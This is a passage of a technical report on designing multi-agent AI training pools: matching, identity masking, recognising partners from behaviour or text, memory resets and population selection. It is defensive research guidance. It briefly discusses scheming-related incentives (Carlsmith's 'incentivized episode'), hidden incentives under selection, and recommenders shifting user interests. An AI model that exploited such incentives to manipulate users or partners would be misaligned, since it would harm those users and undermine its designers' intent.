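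Strangers failed to cooperate even though most were willing to if enough others did. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked people how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves. Two thirds named a number, typically about eight, and the rest said they never would. When the same people then played repeatedly with random partners, they cooperated only 4% of the time.

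Behavior changed immediately when the matching rule changed in the middle of a session. Groups that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs stopped soon after switching to random partners, and groups that had learned to defect among strangers began cooperating when they moved to fixed pairs. This suggests that training agents in fixed pairs might not preserve cooperation after they switch to random partners. Trained agents could respond more slowly than people, though, because they may need further training to adjust.

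In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) put people in groups of four, with a new random partner each round and a 95% chance of another round. Cooperation averaged 59.5%, rising from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two. When they ran the same game with groups of 14, average cooperation was only 23.6%.

| Experiment | Group size | Chance of same partner next round | Chance of another round | Cooperation |
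|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs, fixed pairs | 14 | 100% | 90% | 54.9% |
| Duffy and Ochs, fixed pairs | 6 | 100% | 90% | 50.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs, strangers | 6 | 20% | 90% | 14.9% |
| Duffy and Ochs, strangers | 14 | 7.7% | 90% | 7.5% |
| Camera and Casari, strangers | 4 | 33% | 95% | 59.5% |
| Camera and Casari, strangers | 14 | 7.7% | 95% | 23.6% |

The table's chance of meeting the same partner again assumes that the game continues. Only Duffy and Ochs compared fixed pairs with strangers under the same rules, so their evidence on matching is cleaner. Camera and Casari had no fixed pairs, and their payoffs made cooperation more attractive. A defector in their experiment gained 5 and stood to lose 15 a round if cooperation broke down, while in Duffy and Ochs's experiment both amounts were 10. This difference in payoffs probably explains some of the gap between the two groups of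 14.

Camera and Casari also found that in anonymous groups of four, people who met a defector became less cooperative for many rounds afterwards, roughly as contagion requires. When participants could see everyone's identity and full record, cooperation rose to 81.5%. But they mainly withdrew cooperation from those who had cheated them personally, and tended to ignore what an opponent had done to others. In the earlier inequality, D was substantial for direct victims and small for onlookers, so even a public record may strengthen reputational incentives less than its coverage suggests.

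### Whether a whole pool can come to fear retaliation

Contagion might also keep a pool peaceful in disputes like Chicken. If an agent that is attacked becomes aggressive towards everyone, the attacker will eventually face that aggression. Agents would then hold back because they expect retaliation from the pool in general, even though no single agent has a reputation for toughness.

The mechanism is weaker in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the best reply, so punishment sustains itself once it has spread. In Chicken, an agent gains by standing firm only while more than half of its opponents yield. Once fewer than half yield, it does better to yield, so aggression should stop spreading at about half the pool.

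Even if the whole pool switched to that half-and-half pattern immediately, each agent would still earn 2.5 a round, compared with 3 when everyone yields. An agent gains 2 from the first attack, so the threat of that switch deters it only if γ is at least 0.8. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Agapiou and colleagues, an equally fast collapse of cooperation deters defection if γ is at least 0.5.

Pei describes a related problem in a market where sellers can cheat. A buyer cheated by one seller still expects the next to be honest, so has no reason to stop buying. Deb and González-Díaz found a solution in which buyers delay punishment until after a long opening phase, when a cheated buyer can assume that many others have also stopped cooperating. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce the close coordination on timing that agents would need for this.

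The folk theorem covers Chicken, so patient agents could in principle keep avoiding conflict by using a more elaborate strategy. But the theorem also allows payoffs close to those of a pool where one agent always stands firm and the rest always yield.

Neither Duffy and Ochs nor Camera and Casari tested a shared fear of retaliation, because people in both experiments played the Prisoner's Dilemma. The closest evidence is a version in which Camera and Casari let people pay 5 to take 10 from a partner after seeing that partner's choice. Cooperation in anonymous groups of four rose from 59.5% to 74.2%. People also cooperated more in the first round, before anyone could have punished them (84.5% against 73.5%). This might reflect an expectation that strangers would retaliate, but the difference was not statistically significant in their regression. The penalty also fell directly on the person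 who had just defected, so the experiment does not show retaliation spreading through a group. Wolitzky points to work by Fearon and Laitin that starts from the same theoretical idea to study when conflicts between ethnic groups spiral. For trained agents, a shared fear of retaliation is an inference from models.

An agent in an anonymous pool might also gain from fighting if the fight makes its victim more timid towards everyone. But every agent that later meets the victim would benefit, and the attacker would meet the victim in only one round out of N − 1. A larger pool should therefore weaken this incentive, provided the timidity doesn't spread to other agents.

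### What to record about a pool

A designer should record the pool's size, how often the environment redraws partners, and the expected number of repeat meetings between two agents that have just met, because size alone can be misleading. In a pool of ten agents that plays fifty rounds and redraws partners every round, two agents that meet in the first round can expect 5.4 more meetings. If the environment redraws partners only every ten rounds, they can expect 13.4 more.

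The discount factor belongs in the same record. So does the number of agents with fixed policies, because a few committed defectors can undermine cooperation in a large pool. If matching is not uniform, for example because recent or strong opponents are sampled more often, the chance of meeting the same partner again is no longer 1/(N − 1), and the designer has to count repeat meetings from the training logs.

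## Hiding who the partner is

When the matching rule pairs two agents again, identity masking can keep them from recognising each other. It lowers q, the chance of recognition in the earlier inequality, without changing the payoffs or the schedule of meetings. Masking might therefore stop agents from fighting just to build a reputation. But agents also use identity to avoid fights, and they may still recognise a partner whose name is hidden.

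### Degrees of masking

| What the agent sees | What it can learn about a partner |
|---|---|
| Stable name | How this partner behaves, both within an episode (in memory) and across episodes (in the weights) |
| Noisy name | The same, but less reliably |
| Fresh pseudonym each episode | How this partner has behaved since the episode began |
| Group label | How members of the partner's group tend to behave |
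| No name | How partners behave on average, and what the current one has done since the match began |

Fresh pseudonyms mainly stop the weights from storing a rule about one agent, such as "yield to agent 3". They do little to prevent an agent from building a reputation within an episode, because other agents can recognize it by its pseudonym until the environment replaces it. In a fifty-round episode, an agent can fight in the first round and benefit from its reputation in the other forty-nine. In a single-round episode, a fresh pseudonym has the same effect as no name.

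The effect of a noisy name depends on how often the environment draws the noise. Suppose six agents each have a number, and half the time the environment replaces a partner's number with a random one of the six. An agent that sees "4" once should put a 64% chance on facing agent 4. If the environment draws fresh noise at every step and the agent sees "4" twice in a row, the chance rises to 92%. A designer who wants the agent to stay uncertain therefore has to draw the noise once per pairing and keep the resulting number fixed. Noise also lowers D, the fall in the chance of a challenge, because partners have less reason to respond to a label that is often wrong.

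A group label spreads one agent's record over the whole group. If three agents share a label and one of them fights, opponents become only slightly warier of the label, and the other two agents benefit too. This should weaken the motive to fight for a reputation, though on the evidence here this is an inference.

### A pecking order that depends on names

The pecking-order experiment by Rachum and colleagues is the most direct test of what masking does in disputes. Its six agents met at random for single rounds of Chicken and saw only their opponent's number. The payoffs were:

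| | Opponent yields | Opponent stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| Agent stands firm | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Each agent had its own neural network and trained only against the other five members of its population.

The team defined an agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent as the share of their rounds together in which it played hawk. They called the gap between two agents' aggressiveness towards each other "rapport", so a high rapport means an unequal relationship. If A plays hawk against B 95% of the time and B plays hawk against A 5% of the time, their rapport is 0.9. The team counted a rapport above 0.55 as a dominance relationship.

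The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies. Most of these appeared only once, and none appeared more than three times. Six agents can be ranked from first to last in 720 ways, and if each population had picked one at random, we would expect about 245 different hierarchies. So an agent's rank seems to have been close to random.

Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If an independent coin toss had settled each pair's relationship, about 98% of populations would have had one. How an agent treats one opponent must therefore be connected to how it treats the rest, even though no agent could observe the others' fights. A plausible explanation is that a network that learns to play hawk against one opponent becomes more inclined to play hawk in general.

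The team then replaced the opponent's identifying number with a random one, with a probability that they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained ten populations at each level. As the identity signal became more accurate, rapport gradually rose and the hierarchies became stronger. Since the team varied only the signal, this is good evidence that recognizing opponents causes the hierarchies.

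A hierarchy can also persist in a new population through agents' names. Rachum and colleagues put untrained agents together with a few experienced ones and trained the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' relationships with each other matched the original hierarchy with a median fidelity of 80%, compared with 50% by chance. A designer who replaces most of a pool but reuses the old names may therefore preserve the old hierarchy. Giving every agent a new name should prevent this, although the team did not test it.

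### What the agents lose without names

When agents can recognize each other, one agent in each pair plays hawk and earns 5 while the other yields and gets −2, so they average 1.5 each and never fight. Without recognition, an agent has to treat every opponent alike. If an opponent plays hawk with probability p, playing hawk earns 5(1 − p) − 10p on average and yielding earns −2p. The two are equal when p is 5/13, or about 38%. Playing hawk is better when p is lower, and yielding is better when p is higher, so in the symmetric equilibrium every agent plays hawk with probability 5/13.

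| | Complete pecking order | Symmetric equilibrium without names |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | 0% | 15% |
| One stands firm, one yields | 100% | 47% |
| Both yield | 0% | 38% |
| Average payoff per agent | 1.5 | −0.77 |

Rachum and colleagues measured the hierarchy but not this fight rate, so the right-hand column is a prediction from their payoffs. If the prediction holds, masking would remove any motive to look tough, but the agents would still fight in about one encounter in seven because each would be gambling that its current opponent yields.

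The pecking order is efficient but very unequal. The top agent averages 5 a round, the second-lowest −0.6 and the bottom one −2. With masking, everyone gets −0.77, so only the bottom agent gains from it.

The symmetric equilibrium is the natural prediction when all agents are copies of one policy, but agents with separate networks could split into fixed roles without recognising anyone. With these payoffs, two agents that always play hawk and four that always play dove are also in equilibrium. A third hawk would meet the other two so often that it would do better to yield. With two hawks, fights would occur in 7% of encounters, and each hawk would average 2 and each dove −0.8. Rapport would be lower than in a full pecking order under either equilibrium, so a designer can't tell from a fall in rapport which one has occurred. A designer who masks names should therefore log how often both sides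 fight and whether the same agents always start the fights.

The size of the loss depends on the payoffs. In the milder version of Chicken from the start of the report, agents in a pair with a settled order average 3.5 each, while agents in an anonymous pair average 2.5.

Agents can avoid these fights without names if both members of a pair know who should yield this time. If the environment showed each pair a random cue that assigned the two roles, following it would be an equilibrium, and every agent would average 1.5 over time. The cue wouldn't depend on past behavior, so no agent could earn a better role by fighting.

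### Revealing part of the identity

In theory, a pecking order can survive even when many partners' identities are hidden. Huang and Wu (2022), in *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies*, model agents that play hawk-dove and can remember only some of the others. An agent that can't remember anyone plays the same random mix against every opponent, so clashes occur. But if each agent can remember about half of the others, a complete linear order without clashes is possible.

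With six agents, it is enough for each to remember two others. Agent 2 remembers agent 1 and yields to it, and plays hawk against everyone else. Agent 3 does the same with agents 1 and 2. Agent 4 remembers agents 5 and 6, plays hawk against them and yields to any opponent it doesn't recognise. Agent 1, at the top, always plays hawk and agent 6, at the bottom, always plays dove, so neither needs any memory.

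If a designer applied this to the payoffs above and showed the names of three of the six agents, only the three pairs of unnamed agents would have no basis for an order, so fights could fall from 15% of encounters to 3%. Naming a single agent that everyone yields to would leave ten such pairs and fights in 10% of encounters. These figures assume the least wasteful equilibria. Huang and Wu don't show that learning agents would find these equilibria, and named agents can still profit from being feared.

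Group labels could also support an order, but a harsh one. Suppose the environment labels three agents red and three blue, and blue always yields to red. Only pairs of the same colour would still fight, so the overall rate of fights would be 6%. Red agents would average 2.7 a round and blue agents −1.5 because of their assigned colours.

Language models have formed factions based on labels that had no bearing on their task. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into games where the group had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. No agent gained anything by favouring its own family. When agents could see each other's family names, they agreed more with their own family and formed factions. This happened in all 24 configurations with family labels and in none of the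 12 without. Factions also followed the labels when the team shuffled them to make them false or replaced them with colours. The share of groups that succeeded fell from 96% to 81%.

The team prompted these models rather than training them together, and the games contained no disputes over a resource, so the study doesn't show that labels cause fighting. But it gives reason to doubt that a group label is a harmless compromise between showing a partner's name and showing nothing about it. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding provider and model names from the agents but keeping them in the system that manages the agents, where they remain available for debugging.

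Whether knowing who the other agents are helps or harms cooperation depends on the setting. Groups playing Clean Up cooperated much less when they were anonymous, while in another experiment, telling agents who their partner was led them to defect.

### How agents recognise a partner without its name

An agent can differ from the others in its moves, pauses, starting position or writing. If later partners can use these differences to link it to an earlier fight, it keeps its reputation even though its identity is hidden.

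A partner's actions and their timing can be enough to reveal which model it is. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded how 14 AI models clicked, scrolled and typed while browsing websites. They then trained a program, called a classifier, to guess the model from these records alone. They measured its accuracy with F1, a score that combines the share of a model's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. F1 was above 70% for most models and 96% for the easiest to identify, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

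The classifier recognised partners better when it had more recorded events to work from. Its average F1 score over four sets of tasks was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. If an agent could recognise partners equally well, and F1 were a fair stand-in for q, then in the earlier food example 10 events would be enough to restore the motive to help, which requires q above 0.17. Fifty events would be enough to restore the motive to fight, which requires q above 0.51. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that short encounters protect anonymity better than long ones.

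The classifier relied mostly on timing, so the team added random delays. These greatly reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original records, but one retrained on delayed records recovered most of that accuracy by using what the models clicked instead of when. Prescribing a fixed browsing procedure failed in the same way. On a shopping task, the procedure cut the original classifier's score from 0.917 to 0.443, and retraining raised the score to 0.955. Agents that train together keep adapting to each other, so the retrained classifier is the better guide to what they might learn.

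Agents that exchange messages leak more. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified which of five chat models had written a text 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. Rewriting the texts did not hide much:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy, five chat models |
|---|---|
| Text without special characters | 95.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
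| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Related models were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of one model family, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% by chance. Texts that one model wrote at different sampling settings were barely distinguishable. Removing names may therefore make partners nearly anonymous in a pool of identical copies, at least until separate training makes the copies differ.

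Fresh pseudonyms face a different threat, because an agent only has to recognize that an apparently new partner is one it has met before. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) presents a system that compares two conversations and judges whether they came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions, even if it has never seen that agent before. Given one pair from the same agent and one from different agents, the system scores the matching pair higher 77% of the time. With 50 conversations from each agent, the figure is 94%. A pseudonym could therefore hide an agent fairly well at first but much less well after many episodes.

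### Whether language models can do this themselves

A trained classifier shows that the information is there, but not whether language models notice it without special training. The answer to that question has changed quickly. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a text and a list of its ten possible authors. The models were right about 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and nearly always named a GPT or Claude model. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) got better results by asking only for the author's family. Models recognised their own family fairly well but mostly struggled with the others. They did better with models released before their own training data ended than with later ones (33.8% against 14.9%).

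By late 2026 the best models could name the developer behind a single text without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They were right for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers' models, often mistaking one company's model for another's. So a designer can't count on models failing as they did in 2025 when a pool mixes models from the big developers. Private variants of one model should be harder to identify at first, because no model has read much of their writing, but they would see more of each other's writing as they trained together.

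A model may also recognise its partner without saying so when asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models predict the next word more confidently when reading their own text than when reading another model's, even when the text appears where a user's message would normally be. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Models could also report when someone had inserted text into their responses, but through a different internal mechanism. An agent might therefore respond differently to a copy of itself without being able to say that it had recognised one.

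Models can also identify an opponent's strategy from its moves, though not reliably. In a small pool where every agent plays differently, this reveals which agent the opponent is. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played repeated games and had to work out its opponents' strategies. Against tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate when it identified the strategy correctly. In almost half the cases it failed to identify the strategy, and as both sides kept defecting, it increasingly took its opponent for one that always defects. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports that a standard statistical method could recover players' strategies from long records of moves where language models failed.

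Identity leaks don't always affect play. Del Giudice and colleagues studied model families whose writing styles differed slightly but measurably even without labels, yet no factions formed until labels appeared. Those models had nothing to gain from recognising each other. Reinforcement learning could teach agents to use the same faint signal if doing so raised their reward.

### Testing the mask with a classifier

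A designer can test for leaks by training a classifier to do what the masking is supposed to prevent.

1. Run the training environment with names hidden and record everything an agent observes about its partner, including moves, delays, positions and messages. Keep the true identities in a separate file.
2. Put whole episodes into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier can match two halves of one episode by details that have nothing to do with identity.
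3. Train the classifier to name the partner, and compare it with the best blind guess. In a uniform pool of six that is one in five.
4. Repeat this with only the first 5, 10 or 50 observations. What matters is how much an agent can know by the time it has to decide whether to fight.
5. If the environment uses fresh pseudonyms, also train a classifier on pairs of episodes to judge whether both involve the same partner.
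6. Retrain the classifier after every change to the masking, and again as the agents learn, because their behaviour may become more or less distinctive.

A classifier's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a better classifier might find a signal that the first missed. A classifier also may not transfer between environments. When Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the software that connected the models to the browser, the performance of a classifier trained on the old version fell almost to chance, but training on both versions brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Unseen agents are harder still. Their classifier's ability to flag a model that was not in its training data was only moderate for most models, and worse than chance for one of the easiest to recognise.

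If the test finds a leak, the remedy depends on its source. The environment can hide timing by releasing all moves at fixed intervals rather than adding random delays. It can replace free text with a short menu of messages, since Sun and colleagues could identify which model wrote a text with 58% accuracy even from a summary. Giving agents a common style may also help. When they trained two different base models on the same dialogues, their classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%.

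Of the clues to a partner's identity, its moves are the hardest to hide. If one agent in the pool always plays hawk and the others rarely do, an agent that sees its partner play hawk twice can guess which agent the partner is. The environment could prevent this only by hiding the partner's moves, and then the agent couldn't respond to them at all.

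## Deciding what a reset wipes

An agent can keep its name and still lose its reputation if a reset erases what others know about it. But designers use the word "reset" for several operations. An environment may return every agent to its starting position while the agents keep their memories, or it may clear their memories but leave a public score in place. Even if a reset clears both, partners may still treat an agent differently because training has changed the partners' weights.

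The checklist below shows where the effects of a fight or a favour can persist after a reset. In each row, agent A has acted, and agent C meets A later.

| Where the past survives | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment's state | A still holds the territory it won, or a public score still shows its wins | Restoring the starting state and deleting the records |
| C's memory | C's internal state or written notes show that A fought | Clearing the memory of C and every other onlooker |
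| A's memory | A remembers that C backs off | Clearing A's memory |
| C's weights | C has learned in training to yield to "agent 3" | Restoring C's earlier weights, replacing C, or giving A a new name |
| A's weights | A has learned that early fights tend to pay | Further training under different incentives |
| Selection rule | Training copies A because its earlier fights raised its latest score | Scoring agents in a fresh environment before choosing which to copy |

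Clearing A's own memory does little to remove its reputation, because C still knows what A did and still backs off.

### Episodes that are longer than they look

Ending an episode limits reputational incentives only if training ignores what happens afterwards. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the designer calls an episode, such as a game of chess. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Suppose that each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Even if the designer calls each day an episode, the training algorithm determines whether the agent learns to give.

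Some methods deliberately reward agents across several games. *MAGE* (2026) trains a language model over a sequence of complete games, lets it carry written reflections from one game to the next, and bases its reward on the last game. The opponent stays the same throughout a sequence but doesn't remember earlier games, so the agent can use them to learn about its opponent but not to build a reputation. If opponents remembered earlier games, the same objective could reward an agent for losing a few games to look tough.

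Training an agent across attempts seems to matter more than memory alone. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an agent trained in the ordinary way solved Minesweeper within three attempts 55.1% of the time. Giving it a memory of its earlier attempts raised this to 60.4%, while an agent trained across attempts reached 74.4%. On a shopping task, memory lowered the ordinary agent's success from 75.2% to 74.0%, while training across attempts gave 89.1%. These agents worked alone, so the results don't directly test whether agents learn to build reputations. But they suggest that a designer should check the training objective as well as the memory.

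### Clearing an agent's memory between episodes

The clearest test of a memory reset comes from research on opponent shaping, in which one agent acts so as to change what another learning agent comes to do. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trained an agent called Shaper against partners that learn in the ordinary way. Their set-up contains resets on different schedules:

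- After each episode, the partner updates its weights to do better against Shaper, and loses its memory.
- Shaper keeps its memory until the end of a "trial", a series of episodes against one partner.
- After each trial, Shaper updates its own weights to raise its total reward over the trial, and a new partner arrives.

In one experiment the team cleared Shaper's memory after every episode instead. The game was matching pennies, in which both players choose heads or tails. Shaper gains 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, so it averages 0 against a partner that chooses at random.

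| Episode length | Shaper's reward per round, memory kept | Shaper's reward per round, memory cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Khan and colleagues label the agent with cleared memory "w/o History" in the results table but "w/o context" in the text. The label in the text is probably right, because they define history as information from within an episode and context as information from across episodes, and their reset removed only context.

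The reset made no difference in long episodes because a long episode contains enough history for Shaper to learn from. Suppose a partner favours one side and chooses it 80% of the time, but Shaper doesn't know which side. In the first round Shaper can only guess, which earns 0 on average. In the second it can copy the partner's first choice, which earns 0.36 on average, so a two-round episode averages 0.18 a round. A partner that keeps learning could remove even that gain by switching sides every round. In a 100-round episode, Shaper would soon work out which side the partner favours and average about 0.58.

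Matching pennies has only two players and no onlookers, so this experiment did not measure reputation. The same limit should apply to reputation, though, because a reset has no effect until it happens. In the earlier food example, a fight that every later rival knows about is worthwhile if at least four more meetings follow. If the environment wipes everyone's memory every 50 rounds, fighting is still worthwhile in the first 46 rounds of each 50.

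### When the partner or the map remembers

An agent with no memory can still benefit from its past through what its partner has learned. Khan and colleagues also tested Good Shepherd, an earlier method whose agent has no memory and sees at most the previous move. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 1 a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Two ordinary learners ended up losing 2 each a round, while Good Shepherd lost 1.0 and its partner 1.3. Good Shepherd's behaviour had changed what its partner learned, and that change persisted in the partner's weights from one episode to the next.

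Clearing the first agent's memory can't undo what its partner has learned. A designer would have to restore the partner's earlier weights, or train the agent only on its return within a single episode, so that it gets no direct reward for teaching a partner to behave differently in later episodes. Under the second option, the partner may still learn from what it sees.

The state of the environment can also stand in for an agent's memory. In CoinGame, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Good Shepherd averaged 5.4 an episode and Shaper 4.6, even though Shaper had a memory. Khan and colleagues explain that the current state often reveals past moves. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, one of the players has almost certainly just tried to take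 the other's coin.

A designer who clears memories in the middle of an episode should check the map for traces of earlier events. Later opponents can learn about a fight from an injured rival or a captured territory, even if no agent remembers it. To remove these traces, the designer has to restore the environment's state at the same time.

An agent with memory across episodes may also behave differently in a test with frozen partners than it did while they were learning. Khan and colleagues made a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma stop learning after two episodes. Shaper, which has this memory, responded by switching to exploiting the partner and lost 0.8 a round, while a version without memory across episodes lost 1.25.

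### Keeping a short memory

Clearing all memory of earlier rounds also removes the basis for cooperation between repeat partners, so a designer might prefer to let agents remember only the last few rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds language models could see, from none to 80. Groups of two or three copies of one model played up to 500 rounds of four different games, knowing that another round was very likely. The team tested seven models, which gave 28 combinations of model and game. Five of them show the range of results:

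| Model and game | Cooperation, no memory | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 10% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% |

Cooperation was usually low without memory and rose sharply when models could see one or two past rounds. As the record grew longer, cooperation then fell in 18 of the 28 combinations and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten.

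The record's content mattered as well as its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This resembles the amnesties in Ellison's theory, which stop one defection from undermining cooperation in every later round. But an agent that reads false records can't tell which partners to avoid, so the method would be risky in a pool that contains committed defectors.

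Explicit reasoning often made the decline worse. In one game with an 80-round record, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it had to answer immediately, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The team suggests that models use some of their reasoning to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. These are fairly small or older models, and the researchers didn't train them together, so a designer should repeat the test on the models in use.

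None of the four games was a dispute like Chicken, so the study doesn't show how a short memory affects fighting, but the earlier inequality gives a prediction. In the food example with perfect recognition, if partners forget an act after two more meetings, either fighting or helping brings a later benefit of 1.71. Helping is worthwhile because it reduces the agent's immediate payoff by only 1, but fighting isn't, because it reduces that payoff by 3. A rolling memory applies equally in every round, whereas a reset every 50 rounds leaves early fights worthwhile.

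The prediction could be wrong for two reasons. First, a very short memory may be enough if fights do little harm. The eavesdroppers in Johnstone's model respond only to an opponent's last encounter, and they still increase fighting. Second, habits can outlast the memory that started them. Two agents that copy each other's last move need to remember only one round, but they can keep retaliating indefinitely.

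When a pool redraws partners every round, a short memory makes an agent forget more about its current partner than it would in a fixed pair. In a pool of six, an agent that remembers its own last two rounds has a 36% chance of remembering its current partner, compared with 89% if it remembers ten. The designer should therefore choose memory length and pool size together.

### How selection rewards investments that learners ignore

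A learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0 should never teach an agent to accept a loss for the sake of its reputation, but a training set-up that also copies successful agents can still reward such losses.

An early demonstration came from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They built a small game in which an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

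| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current step's reward and subtracts 1 from the next step's. An agent with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the present, so it should defect every time, and agents trained this way with a standard algorithm did.

The team then added evolutionary population training, replacing the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. The discount factor was still 0, and selection was based only on each agent's reward on the latest step. Even so, agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves. They did so more often in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection.

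The effect appeared even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues give the example of five agents that always cooperate and earn 0 each.

1. Agent 1 switches to defecting and earns 0.5. Training copies it over agent 2.
2. Agent 2 now defects for the first time and earns 0.5. Agent 1 defects for the second time and earns −0.5, so training replaces it with a copy of agent 2, which also defects.
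3. From then on both defectors earn −0.5, less than the three cooperators. Training replaces them with cooperators.

Selection works in this example without comparing agents' long-term totals, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too and is now receiving the benefit. In a separate experiment, the team replaced the copying step with a second learning algorithm that maximised total reward over each interval. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

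Even without selection, Q-learning agents with a discount factor of 0 cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This required a particular starting condition, without which the agents always defected. Still, a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee that an agent ignores the future.

In these experiments the agent invested in its own environment, with no other agent to influence. The equivalent for reputation would be an agent whose earlier fights have made its opponents timid. It scores well at the selection step as a result, so training copies it, along with whatever made it fight. This is an inference, and the selection pressure may be weak. Carlsmith notes that an outer layer of selection can exert much less pressure than the updates training makes directly to an agent's weights.

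Developers can create a similar layer of selection without a population. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses recommender systems that count only immediate reward, but which developers repeatedly deploy and retrain on long-term metrics. In theory, under certain conditions, such a system eventually behaves as if it had been planning ahead. The paper suggests thinking of the system's horizon as the longest horizon of any metric it optimises. By the same argument, a team that repeatedly keeps whichever version earned the most over a month of play may be rewarding reputations that last a month, even if each training episode lasts a minute.

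Ranking agents against each other can also encourage fighting for a reason unrelated to reputation. If agent A loses 3 in a fight and a rival loses 5, A gains on that rival but loses ground to every agent that stayed out, so this incentive should matter mainly in small populations.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They ran as many copies of the environment as there were learners and moved every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to a competitor, which occupies that copy next. Cooperating lowers the learner's rank through both its own loss and its competitor's gain.

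Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection in most settings. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every reported run.

Context swapping failed in a simulation of news recommendation. Twenty recommenders learned to predict which articles users would click. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked what they saw. A recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by changing users' interests or which users returned. With evolutionary population training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger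 and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the environment become different over time, so the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another.

The same problem could arise with reputation. Agents in one copy of an environment might settle into a peaceful convention while those in another fight constantly, and a learner that moves between the copies would have to adjust each time. Context swapping also works only if a learner leaves behind the benefit of its past fights. If A moves to a new copy and its public record goes with it, A still profits from having fought. If A leaves its name behind, the next learner to play as "agent 3" inherits A's reputation.

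An alternative is to let agents train as usual but score them for selection in a fresh environment, with partners that have no memory of them and no record to consult. A reputation built in training would then not help an agent get selected. The scoring games would also have to be short, or an agent could build a new reputation during them. Krueger and colleagues did not test this.

### Selection among language models without memory

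More recent experiments have applied selection to language models by copying prompts instead of weights. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, for example, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and had no information about how the market paid them. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the team replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

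In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged agents for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote, agents cut their output from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The second market didn't reward or punish accuracy, but accuracy fell because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully.

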